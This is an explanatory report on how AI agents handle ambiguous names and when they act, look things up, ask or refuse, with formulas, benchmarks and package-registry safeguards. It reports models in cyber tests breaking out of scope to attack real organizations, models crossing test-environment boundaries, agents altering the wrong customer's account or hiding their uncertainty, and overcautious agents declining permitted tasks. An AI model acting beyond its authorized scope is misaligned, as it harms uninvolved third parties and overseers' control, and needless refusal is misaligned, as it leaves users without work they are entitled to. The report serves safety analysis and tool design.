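Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause, but thinks it exposed a fault in the models that pre-release testing had missed. Anthropic is judging its own products, but METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. METR had not published a report on them by early December 2026.

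### What would have prevented the attacks?

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 and the real company | Mythos 5 and the package |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the test off from the internet | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| A written list of permitted systems | Would probably have helped | Would probably have helped, but less reliably late in the run |
| A reserved domain for the fictional company | Would have removed the matching domain, but not a similar company name | No effect |
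| Registering the package name before the test | No effect | Would have blocked this package |

Network isolation is the strongest of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened with it. But Anthropic had thought its tests were isolated and had told the models so, so somebody also has to check the isolation before each test. OpenAI's earlier incident shows that a capable model may break out anyway. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers can use the internet.

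A written scope would have given the models something to check a new target against. In July, Anthropic thought a clear scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The September experiments only partly support this. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs. When it had taken one more turn after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns in 40%. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely. The researchers added these reminders after the model had gone astray, so a scope set out at the start might work better. But the model would have to keep following it for hundreds or thousands of turns.

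Separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show that setting a scope doesn't always keep models within it. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks that models could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. An OpenAI model also took two unsanctioned actions. AISI considers it a possible cause that it hadn't told the models how they could and couldn't use the internet. Its cyber tests no longer allow internet access by default.

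A reserved domain name would have solved only part of the problem. If Irregular had put its fictional company under a reserved ending such as .test, no real website could have had the same domain. But Opus 4.7 was looking for anything connected with the company, and nobody can reserve a company name worldwide, so it might still have found the similarly named business through a search.

Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before every run, because people keep registering new domains. This is sensible, but its check missed the domain that caused the original problem, and the same check might miss it again. Irregular could also have registered the package name on the real PyPI with a harmless placeholder.

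Giving the model a working way to quit might have helped as well. Anthropic re-ran its research model's test from the point where the target had disappeared, this time telling the model that it could end a broken test without penalty, and the model did so in every re-run. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the test didn't work. The model eventually broke into an unrelated organization's system.

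### How much of this applies to ordinary use?

Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The tested models also ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic ran those classifiers on the three main transcripts and found that they would have ended each session before the model reached the internet. A different safeguard, which reviews what Anthropic's coding agent does, would have denied 55% of Opus 4.7's actions. In a few re-runs after such a denial, that model generally stopped attacking the real site.

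Anthropic gave several models the transcript up to the point where Opus 4.7 found the company and let them take one turn. Newer models held back more often. Opus 4.7 did so in about 17% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in just under half and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. The test is limited because it covers only one turn and starts from a transcript that Opus 4.7 wrote. A model that held back could still attack later, and one that had done all the work itself might not have gone looking for the company.

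Models can also push past limits outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave them ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic designed the tests to draw out this behavior, so the percentages don't predict how often a user would see it.

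None of these experiments tested whether an agent would confuse two companies during everyday work, but the error in the Opus 4.7 case doesn't require hacking. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old test accounts from a client's system, and the agent's login also works on the system of another client with a similar name. The agent could easily take the similar name and the working login as permission to delete accounts there. Tools that detect and block cyberattacks probably wouldn't stop it, because the user did ask the agent to delete accounts.

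## When should an agent act, look up, ask or refuse?

When a name is ambiguous, an agent can act on its best guess, look for more evidence, ask the user or refuse. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much damage a wrong guess would do and how much trouble asking would cause. A fairly good guess is usually enough for opening a file, but even a 95% chance of being right is too low for installing software.

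In tests, agents often fail to notice that a name is ambiguous, and many of their questions are about things the user has already told them. Users are unreliable too. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among an agent's requests for approval, fewer than one in seven stopped it.

### Six policies for one request

Suppose a user types "install falcon" in a project with both Python and JavaScript code, and PyPI and npm each have a package named falcon. The agent could follow any of six policies for resolving the name.

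| Policy | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest candidate | Installs the PyPI package, because Falcon is best known as a Python framework | It will sometimes be wrong, and the user may not notice |
| Follow a fixed order | Tries PyPI, then npm, and installs the first match | The order ignores the request, and a stranger can register a name that is missing from the first registry |
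| Accept only full identifiers | Replies that it needs the registry as well as the name | Users often don't know these details, and may copy wrong ones |
| Look up, then act | Reads the project's list of dependencies and both package pages, then installs the one that fits | The search may find a look-alike, or leave two candidates |
| Ask | "Do you mean the Python web framework or the npm package?" | The user may not know, or may be away |
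| Refuse | Installs nothing and explains why | The user gets nothing, even if the obvious guess was right |

Programmers like a fixed order because it is predictable, but it can hide the other matches. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated shop where customer service agents looked up customers by name and zip code. The researchers took 87 tasks, gave each customer a double with the same name and zip code, and ran 13 models with several versions of the lookup tool.

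One version returned only the first match in the shop's records. When that match was the double, agents changed the double's account or used its payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether they had the right person. Two of the newest models still did so in about a fifth of conversations.

Listing both customers reduced these mistakes. Averaged over both orders, agents changed the wrong account in 4 to 5% of conversations with the full list, compared with 12 to 13% with the first match. But agents with the full list also revealed the double's private data in 30 to 39% of conversations.

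A third version asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, which is close to accepting only full identifiers. Agents could no longer reach the wrong account, and they finished about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer. However, the simulated customers knew their street and told the truth. Few people who want to clone a repository know its owner as well as they know their own address.

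### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's best candidate is right, B the benefit of acting on the right one, H the harm of acting on the wrong one, and c the burden of asking the user a question, mostly their time. We assume for now that the answer always resolves the ambiguity.

- Acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average.
- Asking first is worth B − c.
- Refusing is worth 0.

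Asking is better than acting when B − c is greater than pB − (1 − p)H, which simplifies to:

(1 − p)(B + H) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the total loss from a wrong guess, which is the lost benefit plus the harm. Suppose p = 0.95, B = 1 and c = 0.2. Opening the wrong file mostly wastes a little time, so let H be 1. A wrong package could steal the user's passwords, so let H be 100.

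| | Open a file (H = 1) | Install a package (H = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − p)(B + H) | 0.10 | 5.05 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.90 | −4.05 |
| Value of asking first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Value of refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence above which acting beats asking | 90% | 99.8% |

The agent should open the file but ask before the install. These numbers are invented, but the install decision doesn't depend much on them. Asking would still be better if the harm were 10 instead of 100.

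The table also shows why a single confidence threshold can't suit every action. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the effort of answering it. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds in tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

An agent doesn't need to ask about every ambiguity. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a program calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stays unknown, and the test includes facts that wouldn't change the plan. If a user has two identical copies of notes.md and the agent only has to read one, it can open either.

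*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) provides figures that can be used in the formula. It tested five models on 60 office tasks such as "email Alex about the launch". Agents that had to act at once chose the right tool every time, but used it on the wrong person, document or event in 26% of runs and succeeded in the other 74%. Agents that could act only if one candidate was clearly better than the rest never chose a wrong target, but finished only 32% of tasks.

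If an unfinished task is worth nothing, the cautious policy is better when H is more than about 1.6 times B. This is probably true of sending and deleting, but not of reading. The cautious agents also declined to act too often. They did so in 68% of runs, although they lacked enough information in only about 8%.

### Looking before asking

A lookup is usually cheaper than a question, but it can leave some errors. Let k be its cost and e the chance that the agent still has the wrong candidate afterwards. Looking up and then acting is worth B − e(B + H) − k, so it is better than asking when:

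e(B + H) + k < c

With k = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, a lookup can replace a question about a file if it leaves an error rate below 9.5%. For an install, the rate has to be below about 0.19%, or one in 530. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, about 7% of repository addresses were still wrong after a web search. A search with that error rate would justify opening the project's page, but not running its code.

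An agent can also do a lookup first and ask only if more than one candidate remains. Suppose more than one remains in 10% of cases, and in another 0.1% the lookup leaves a single candidate that is wrong. For an install, the average loss is then 0.01 from the lookup, 0.02 from the questions and 0.10 from the remaining mistakes. The total of 0.13 is less than the 0.2 from asking every time, and the user gets a tenth as many questions.

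Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Before an agent acts on a record, it must have confirmed that only one fits, or the user must have resolved the ambiguity. Otherwise, the agent must tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This applies however unlikely a mix-up seems. For an irreversible action, the formula is nearly as strict as this rule because it requires almost complete certainty. For opening a file, the formula is more lenient, though an agent could satisfy both by opening the more likely file and mentioning the other.

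The researchers also proved that if every lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, no agent can act less often when two match before it asks. A prompt that makes the agent more careful therefore makes it hesitate equally in both cases. When they added such a prompt, most agents became much less likely to act when only one record matched, but hardly any better at telling the two cases apart.

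### Do agents notice that a name is ambiguous?

The same study tested requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent went ahead, for 36 earlier models and for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
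| The first of two, with no hint of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier models could report the search total correctly when asked, but still cancelled the reservation they could see. The newest models always opened the second record when the total included it, but without any sign that it existed, they went ahead with the cancellation almost every time.

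Models have improved a good deal since the first experiments of this kind. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model remove most of the details from 500 bug reports. Each agent received either the full or the shortened version of a report and could question a simulated user who had the full version. A perfect agent would ask about every shortened report and none of the full ones.

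| Model | Prompt | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask if anything is unclear | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | May ask if anything is unclear | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical to success | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Encouragement improved Claude's judgement, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they may have missed some later ones. But their shortened reports were vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. The prompts in such tests can also alert the model to gaps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the prompt warns the model that the task may be missing critical information, which users seldom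 do.

Agents find it harder to notice missing information when the gap appears only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five facts, or made them unclear, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models solved 67 to 91% of the tasks when they had all the facts, but 1 to 39% when they had to ask for the missing ones. That drop exaggerates the problem, because an agent that missed one fact failed the whole task. A fairer measure is the share of gaps that agents asked about, which ranged from 14 to 61%.

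One side experiment supports looking before asking. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Similarly, an agent may have to open both package pages before it can tell that "falcon" is ambiguous.

An agent that always asked or refused would look good in a test of only ambiguous tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent earned credit for a pair only if it got both tasks right, and random choices would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% overall, and the best score on the pairs about ambiguous actions was 53.3%.

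The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. This is a serious weakness because, in the formula, whether to ask depends mainly on the harm. The models might have recognized the greater harm if asked, but it didn't affect what they did.

An agent can also succeed by guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents chose items on websites for a user whose request needed clarifying. The researchers reviewed 78 runs that ended with the right item. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request, and in only three did it receive an answer first.

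### What makes a question useful?

Newer models ask more often, though many of their questions don't help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave things out. On requests for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, 24% were about something the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant. Some of the 53% were probably requests for confirmation, which can be sensible before an important action.

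An agent that asks a vague question usually gets a vague answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a figure from a financial table covering two years. One model asked for "more context", and the user repeated the request. Another asked which period the user meant, and then gave the right figure.

When a name is ambiguous, the best question usually lists the candidates with a difference the user will recognize. Babu and Indukuri suggest asking whether the user means the Alex on the launch team or the one in customer success, instead of "Which Alex do you mean?" The user also has to know the answer. Someone who heard about a project from a friend may not know who owns it, but could probably say what it does. In the simulated shop, the two newest models changed an account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of these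 changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one.

An agent can also ask fewer questions by first finding out what it can for itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per task. When the prompt required Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it asked six and obtained only slightly more information.

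Answers may be wrong. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* contradicted their own task in 9% of answers. If a is the chance that the agent still has the wrong candidate after the answer, the condition for asking becomes (1 − p − a)(B + H) > c. When a is as large as the original chance of error, asking has no benefit. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a related result for agents deciding whether a change in a user's stored preferences is genuine. Asking can be worthwhile even when answers are sometimes wrong, but the proof doesn't show how accurate real users are.

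Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model for asking about information it lacked and avoiding unnecessary questions. It then solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on. An agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86% of vague requests and was right 84% of the time about whether a request needed a question. Other training methods produced similar rates of asking but much worse judgement, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of progress.

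### Can an agent know how likely it is to be wrong?

The formula requires a value for p, but a model's own confidence is often a poor estimate of it. Trinh and colleagues found that agents were frequently fully confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed a gap in their knowledge. Asking the model several times doesn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave the same wrong owner for vibe-kanban every time.

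Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit errors even when a model's confidence is inaccurate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. One of their examples is a robot that receives the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. For an agent choosing between names, the method would work like this:

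1. Collect past requests, such as 99 of them, and label the right candidate for each.
2. Record the score, from 0 to 1, that the model gave to each right candidate, and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model doubted the right answer.
3. Choose the error rate to allow, such as 5%. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 95th. (For N requests and error rate ε, take number (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.)
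4. Subtract that result from 1 to get a threshold. If the 95th result is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2.
5. For a new request, keep every candidate that scores at least 0.2. If exactly one remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

If the candidates for "falcon" score 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first remains, so the agent installs it. If they score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the first two remain, so the agent asks.

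At least 95% of the time, the right candidate will be among those that remain. If the new request comes from the same mix as the other 99, its result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the cutoff. The guarantee still holds when the model's confidence scores are poor, because more candidates then remain and the agent asks more often.

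KnowNo mostly met its targets. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person, with only partial information about that person's tastes. With a success target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of trials. In another test, the researchers replaced the usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters. The system still met its target, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

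The guarantee fails when new requests differ from those used to set the threshold. The models that Spira and colleagues tested correctly named the owners of famous old projects but rarely those of recent ones. An agent whose threshold was set on the old projects could give a wrong owner a high score, keep only that candidate and clone a stranger's repository without asking the user. Adding recent projects to the sample would help, but only until newer projects became popular.

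Even when the requests don't change, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. An agent could be right 99% of the time on familiar names and half the time on rare ones, and still meet a 95% target. The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, although installing the wrong package is far worse than picking the wrong file. In the example above, installs need an error rate of about 0.2%, and the method requires at least 500 labelled requests to guarantee that. Labelling is quick, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 simple cases in about an hour and a half, but finding 500 requests that resemble next month's is much harder.

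Attackers deliberately change the requests an agent faces. They can find out which wrong names a model tends to produce and register them. The model's confidence stays the same, but H rises sharply because a mistake that used to end in an error message now runs the attacker's code. An estimate of H based on past mistakes, most of which were harmless, is therefore far too low. Attackers can also raise e by writing the description the agent finds when it looks up the name.

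### When people approve everything

Many agents "ask" by displaying a command and waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

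The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than a real user would. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through.

Other evidence suggests that people approve by habit. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Of the 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. An agent shouldn't take 20 approvals in a row as evidence that the user trusts it with the next install.

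Suppose the user stops 13.6% of wrong installs and approves all the right ones. With the earlier numbers, asking for approval is worth 0.95 − (0.05 × 0.864 × 100) − 0.2, or −3.57, which is slightly better than installing at once (−4.05) but far worse than refusing. Users could stop even fewer installs when the mistake is in the name, because a command that installs the wrong falcon doesn't look dangerous.

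The content of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code the file's author put in it.

Asking the user to choose between candidates may work better than asking a yes-or-no question, because the user can't just click "yes". Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single commands. This is only weak evidence that people read plans more carefully, since plans may contain more to disagree with. Nobody seems to have tested whether people also pick the first candidate in a list by habit.

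Each unnecessary question probably also makes the next answer less reliable, which the formula leaves out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who grow more likely to approve with every request. Asking less often reduced successful attacks only if the remaining requests were the important ones. This result depends on assumptions about fatigue, but it fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. An agent that asks which copy of notes.md to open may waste attention that the user will need when deciding whether to approve an install.

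### When nobody can answer

Some agents run overnight, and others have instructions not to interrupt. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complained that Claude Code kept doing things nobody had requested. When Milco looked for the reason, the agent quoted a passage from its standing instructions saying that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task". Agents may not report their own instructions exactly, but such an instruction would explain the behaviour.

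If the agent can't ask, acting is better than refusing only when p is greater than H/(B + H). This threshold is 50% for the file and 99% for the install, so with a 95% chance of being right, the agent should open the file but not install the package.

The agent can usually still do part of the job. It could finish everything that doesn't depend on the package and leave a question for the user to answer in the morning. It could also choose a less harmful version of the action, such as drafting an email without sending it or downloading a package without running its code. This lowers H, so a less certain guess may be good enough.

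The agent then has to tell the user what it assumed, and earlier models often didn't. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of these models a tool for undoing their actions. Twelve went ahead even though the search had counted a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the uncertainty in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Asking a person to approve every irreversible action might not cause much delay. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible. But a model made that estimate from limited information, and the paper's example of an irreversible action was emailing a customer. The model may not have counted installing a package, since a user can uninstall it, but uninstalling a malicious package doesn't undo any password theft.

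An agent should also refuse when the user has no right to authorize the action. The formula doesn't cover this, because it includes only the chance of picking the wrong thing. When Opus 4.7 found a real company with its target's name, confirming which company it was would not have given the model permission to attack it. Asking the person running the test would not have helped either, because that person had no right to give permission.

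## How can tools keep a name from silently reaching the wrong thing?

An agent that doesn't notice an ambiguous name won't ask about it, but its tools can still refuse to act on a bare name. In one design, a resolver works out what the name refers to, a policy program checks the answer against the user's rules, and the tool that installs, sends or deletes accepts only an answer that has passed the check.

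Many of the needed safeguards already exist, including lockfiles, waiting periods for new packages and limits on which web addresses an agent may open, but each stops only some mistakes. In one study, a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious package releases, but someone who registers a name that models invent can get past it by waiting two days. None of these safeguards can detect that a genuine, well-maintained package isn't the one the user had in mind.

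### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output.

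Hardy explained that the compiler held permissions from two sources, the user and the operating system, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking names didn't solve this. The compiler couldn't reject every file in its directory, because some users might have good reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

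Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a file the user could write to. The compiler would never handle the file's name, so it couldn't use its own permission to write to whatever file that name referred to.

Agents constantly take a name from a message or web page and act on it with the permissions of the user's logins. In the earlier example of two clients with similar names, the agent's login worked on both systems. If the agent had held a capability for only one system, it couldn't have deleted accounts on the other.

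*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three popular software packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three limit which tools a model can call, but none checks by default whether the operator permits the particular values in a call. An install tool built this way would accept any package name, because any name is valid text.

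Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each value with a list that a person wrote beforehand and that the model can't change. In one test, a fraudulent message led each of two models to attempt an unauthorized payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which had exposed a bug in an earlier version. The developer was testing their own tool, but the result is believable because ScopeGate is ordinary code that compares account numbers. This would be harder to do for packages, since nobody can list in advance every package a programmer will need.

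### Private names for public things

*Names*, an essay the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn put online around 2001, argues that names can be distributed, secure or easy for people to read, but only two of these at once. *Petnames* (2006), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, says that domain names are easy to read and work everywhere but aren't secure, as phishing shows.

A petname system gets around this by pairing a long, unique identifier, which software uses, with a private name that each user chooses. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, revised 2025) compares this to a phone's contact list, where "Mom" stands for a number and appears when that number calls. If a second branch of a pizza chain calls under the same name as the first, the paper's design shows it as "Pizza Piano.2", so the user doesn't mistake it for the branch they already know.

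A project could store "falcon" as a petname for one package on PyPI. An agent asked to "install falcon" would then not have to guess. If it chose a different package anyway, the tool would show that package's full identifier without the familiar name, which might alert the user. The Discord agent that accepted an impostor called Chris could similarly have stored "owner" as a petname for its owner's user ID.

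Petnames don't help the first time someone uses a name, because somebody still has to save the right identifier. They also don't help if the identifier can change hands. For example, a petname for a GitHub address leads to whoever holds the handle now.

### Installing falcon in separate steps

Suppose a user types "install falcon" in the project with both Python and JavaScript code, and nobody has saved a petname yet.

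1. The agent sends the resolver the word "falcon" and a note that it came from the user's message.
2. The resolver checks the registries that the project uses and returns two candidates, the falcon packages on PyPI and npm.
3. The agent asks which one the user means, since a wrong install could do far more harm than a question. The user chooses the Python web framework.
4. The resolver picks a version and a file, and records where both came from.
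5. The policy program checks this record. In this project, packages must come from PyPI or npm, and releases must be at least seven days old.
6. The policy program stores the approved record and gives the agent a code that stands for it.
7. The agent passes the code to the install tool. The tool retrieves the record, downloads that exact file, confirms that its contents match and installs it.

The install tool never looks up "falcon" again, because a second lookup might return a different result from the one the policy program checked.

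The code in step 6 has to be impossible to guess, because a model could easily write a convincing record of its own. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses codes of this kind to keep private data away from agents, and suggests computing them like this:

code = HMAC-SHA256(key, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

The nonce is a random value that the system uses only once, and ‖ joins the values. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the secret key, which the agent never receives. As in step 7, a separate program verifies the approval, then looks up what the code stands for and acts.

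The user could see a record like this one, with invented details:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name in the request | falcon, from the user's message |
| Full identifier | pkg:pypi/falcon@4.2.0 |
| Reason for choosing it | The user chose the Python framework over npm's falcon |
| Publisher | Automated release from github.com/falconry/falcon |
| Released | 24 days ago |
| File fingerprint | sha256:9f3c… |
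| Policy result | Allowed: approved registry, more than seven days old |
| Other packages it installs | None |

This record is easier to check than a bare command, but people approve most requests out of habit, so the policy shouldn't depend on anyone reading the record. It is probably more useful afterwards, when somebody wants to know why a package is in the project.

The policy program can also apply stricter rules to a name from a web page than to one from the user. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a system called CaMeL that tracks where data comes from for this purpose. One model plans the work using only the user's request, and another reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. Ordinary code then checks the origin of each value before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test of prompt injection, with little change in the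 number of tasks completed. Tracking the origin wouldn't have helped with falcon, though, because the ambiguous word came from the user.

The design's main weakness is that an agent that can run any command can type `pip install falcon` and skip the resolver. To prevent this, a developer has to block the command line's direct access to package registries, so that every download goes through the resolver. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a possible attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Willison doubts that Anthropic's automated check of commands could stop this. The resolver would at least require a record for the second package, but it would still accept a package that was old enough and came from PyPI.

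### What a full identifier settles

A typed address includes the kind of thing it refers to, so `file:///project/notes.md` can only be a file and `https://notes.md` can only be a website. Tools that require typed addresses can't confuse the two. This works for every ending, unlike the proposed list of endings that apps shouldn't auto-link.

A package URL, such as pkg:pypi/falcon@4.2.0, does the same for packages. It gives the package's type, name and version, and can include an owner. But the type alone doesn't always determine which registry to use. Stufft distinguishes an "abstract" name like `spam` from a "concrete" one like `pypi.org:spam`, and an installer has to derive the concrete name from the abstract one. A package URL of type "pypi" refers to the public registry unless it specifies another, so the URL for PyTorch's own torchtriton would have to specify PyTorch's registry.

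A model can write a wrong identifier as fluently as a right one. The format shows which package the agent chose, but not whether that choice is correct.

Names that include an owner, such as @clerk/eslint-plugin, also stop strangers from publishing under that owner's prefix. PyPI has no equivalent. Add-ons for the web framework Django by convention have names starting with "django-". *PEP 752*, a proposal to let organizations reserve such prefixes, warns that this convention makes projects like Django especially vulnerable to squatting. Owner names are less useful when the agent has the wrong owner, as in the 100 answers that attributed vibe-kanban to Anthropic.

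A registry can reduce the harm when a package's owner leaves. OpenSSF's *Principles for Package Repository Security* recommends that registries prevent anyone from reusing a deleted package's name and version together. As worded, this would still let a stranger publish a new version under the old name, so blocking reuse of the name entirely is safer.

### Lockfiles preserve mistakes too

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and changing a single character changes the hash. When somebody reinstalls the project, the installer computes the hash of each download and stops if one doesn't match. A stranger who has taken over a package's name therefore can't replace a file that the project has already recorded.

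However, the hash only confirms that the file matches the first one. If an agent chose the wrong falcon, the lockfile will install it on every machine. Stufft's proposal treats people who use hashes as protected because other checks should have run when the installer recorded the hashes.

Adding a stricter rule later may not correct the mistake. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that pnpm 10, a JavaScript package installer, usually keeps a version already in the lockfile, even if the project's current security policy would block it. An agent that can edit the lockfile can also add a wrong package, so the policy program should check every change to the lockfile.

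### Which registry comes first?

Some installers avoid dependency confusion by searching registries in a fixed order. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, the Python installer uv stops at the first registry that has the package, and by default it tries PyPI last. If a company lists its private registry first, a stranger can't replace the company's acme-utils package by publishing version 99.0.0 on PyPI, as they could with pip.

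The order protects only names that the private registry contains. If that registry returns "not found", uv always continues to the next one, and users can't change this. A misspelled or deleted internal name can therefore still lead to a stranger's package. A failed login used to have the same effect, according to a note from uv's developers, but uv now stops if the private registry rejects the login.

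Tying each package to a registry is safer. For example, a project can configure uv to get torch only from PyTorch's registry, and to get nothing else from there. But according to the documentation for the package server velodex, such settings need a lot of upkeep because people have to repeat them in every project and for every tool. velodex puts the rule on the server instead, so installers have one registry address and no other to fall back on.

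Stufft proposes that installers stop with an error when they find the same name in several registries, unless the registries show that it is the same project. The operator of a mirror can declare which project it copies. A project that publishes in two registries has to list both addresses in both of them, so a stranger can't create the link alone.

This would make a silent mistake visible, but it would also let a stranger interrupt a company's installs by registering one of its internal names on PyPI. The company could fix that by specifying a registry for the package. Python's developers have accepted the proposal only provisionally, because it specifies what registries publish and leaves installers free to ignore it. They want to see it working in PyPI, another registry and pip before making it final.

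### Waiting a few days

An installer with a waiting period, often called a cooldown, ignores releases younger than a set age. This gives security companies time to find malware. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to reach users.

According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update tool Renovate introduced a waiting period for new releases in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, and a withdrawal could break projects that had already adopted it. The main JavaScript and Python installers added waiting periods in 2025 and 2026 for security.

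Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases.

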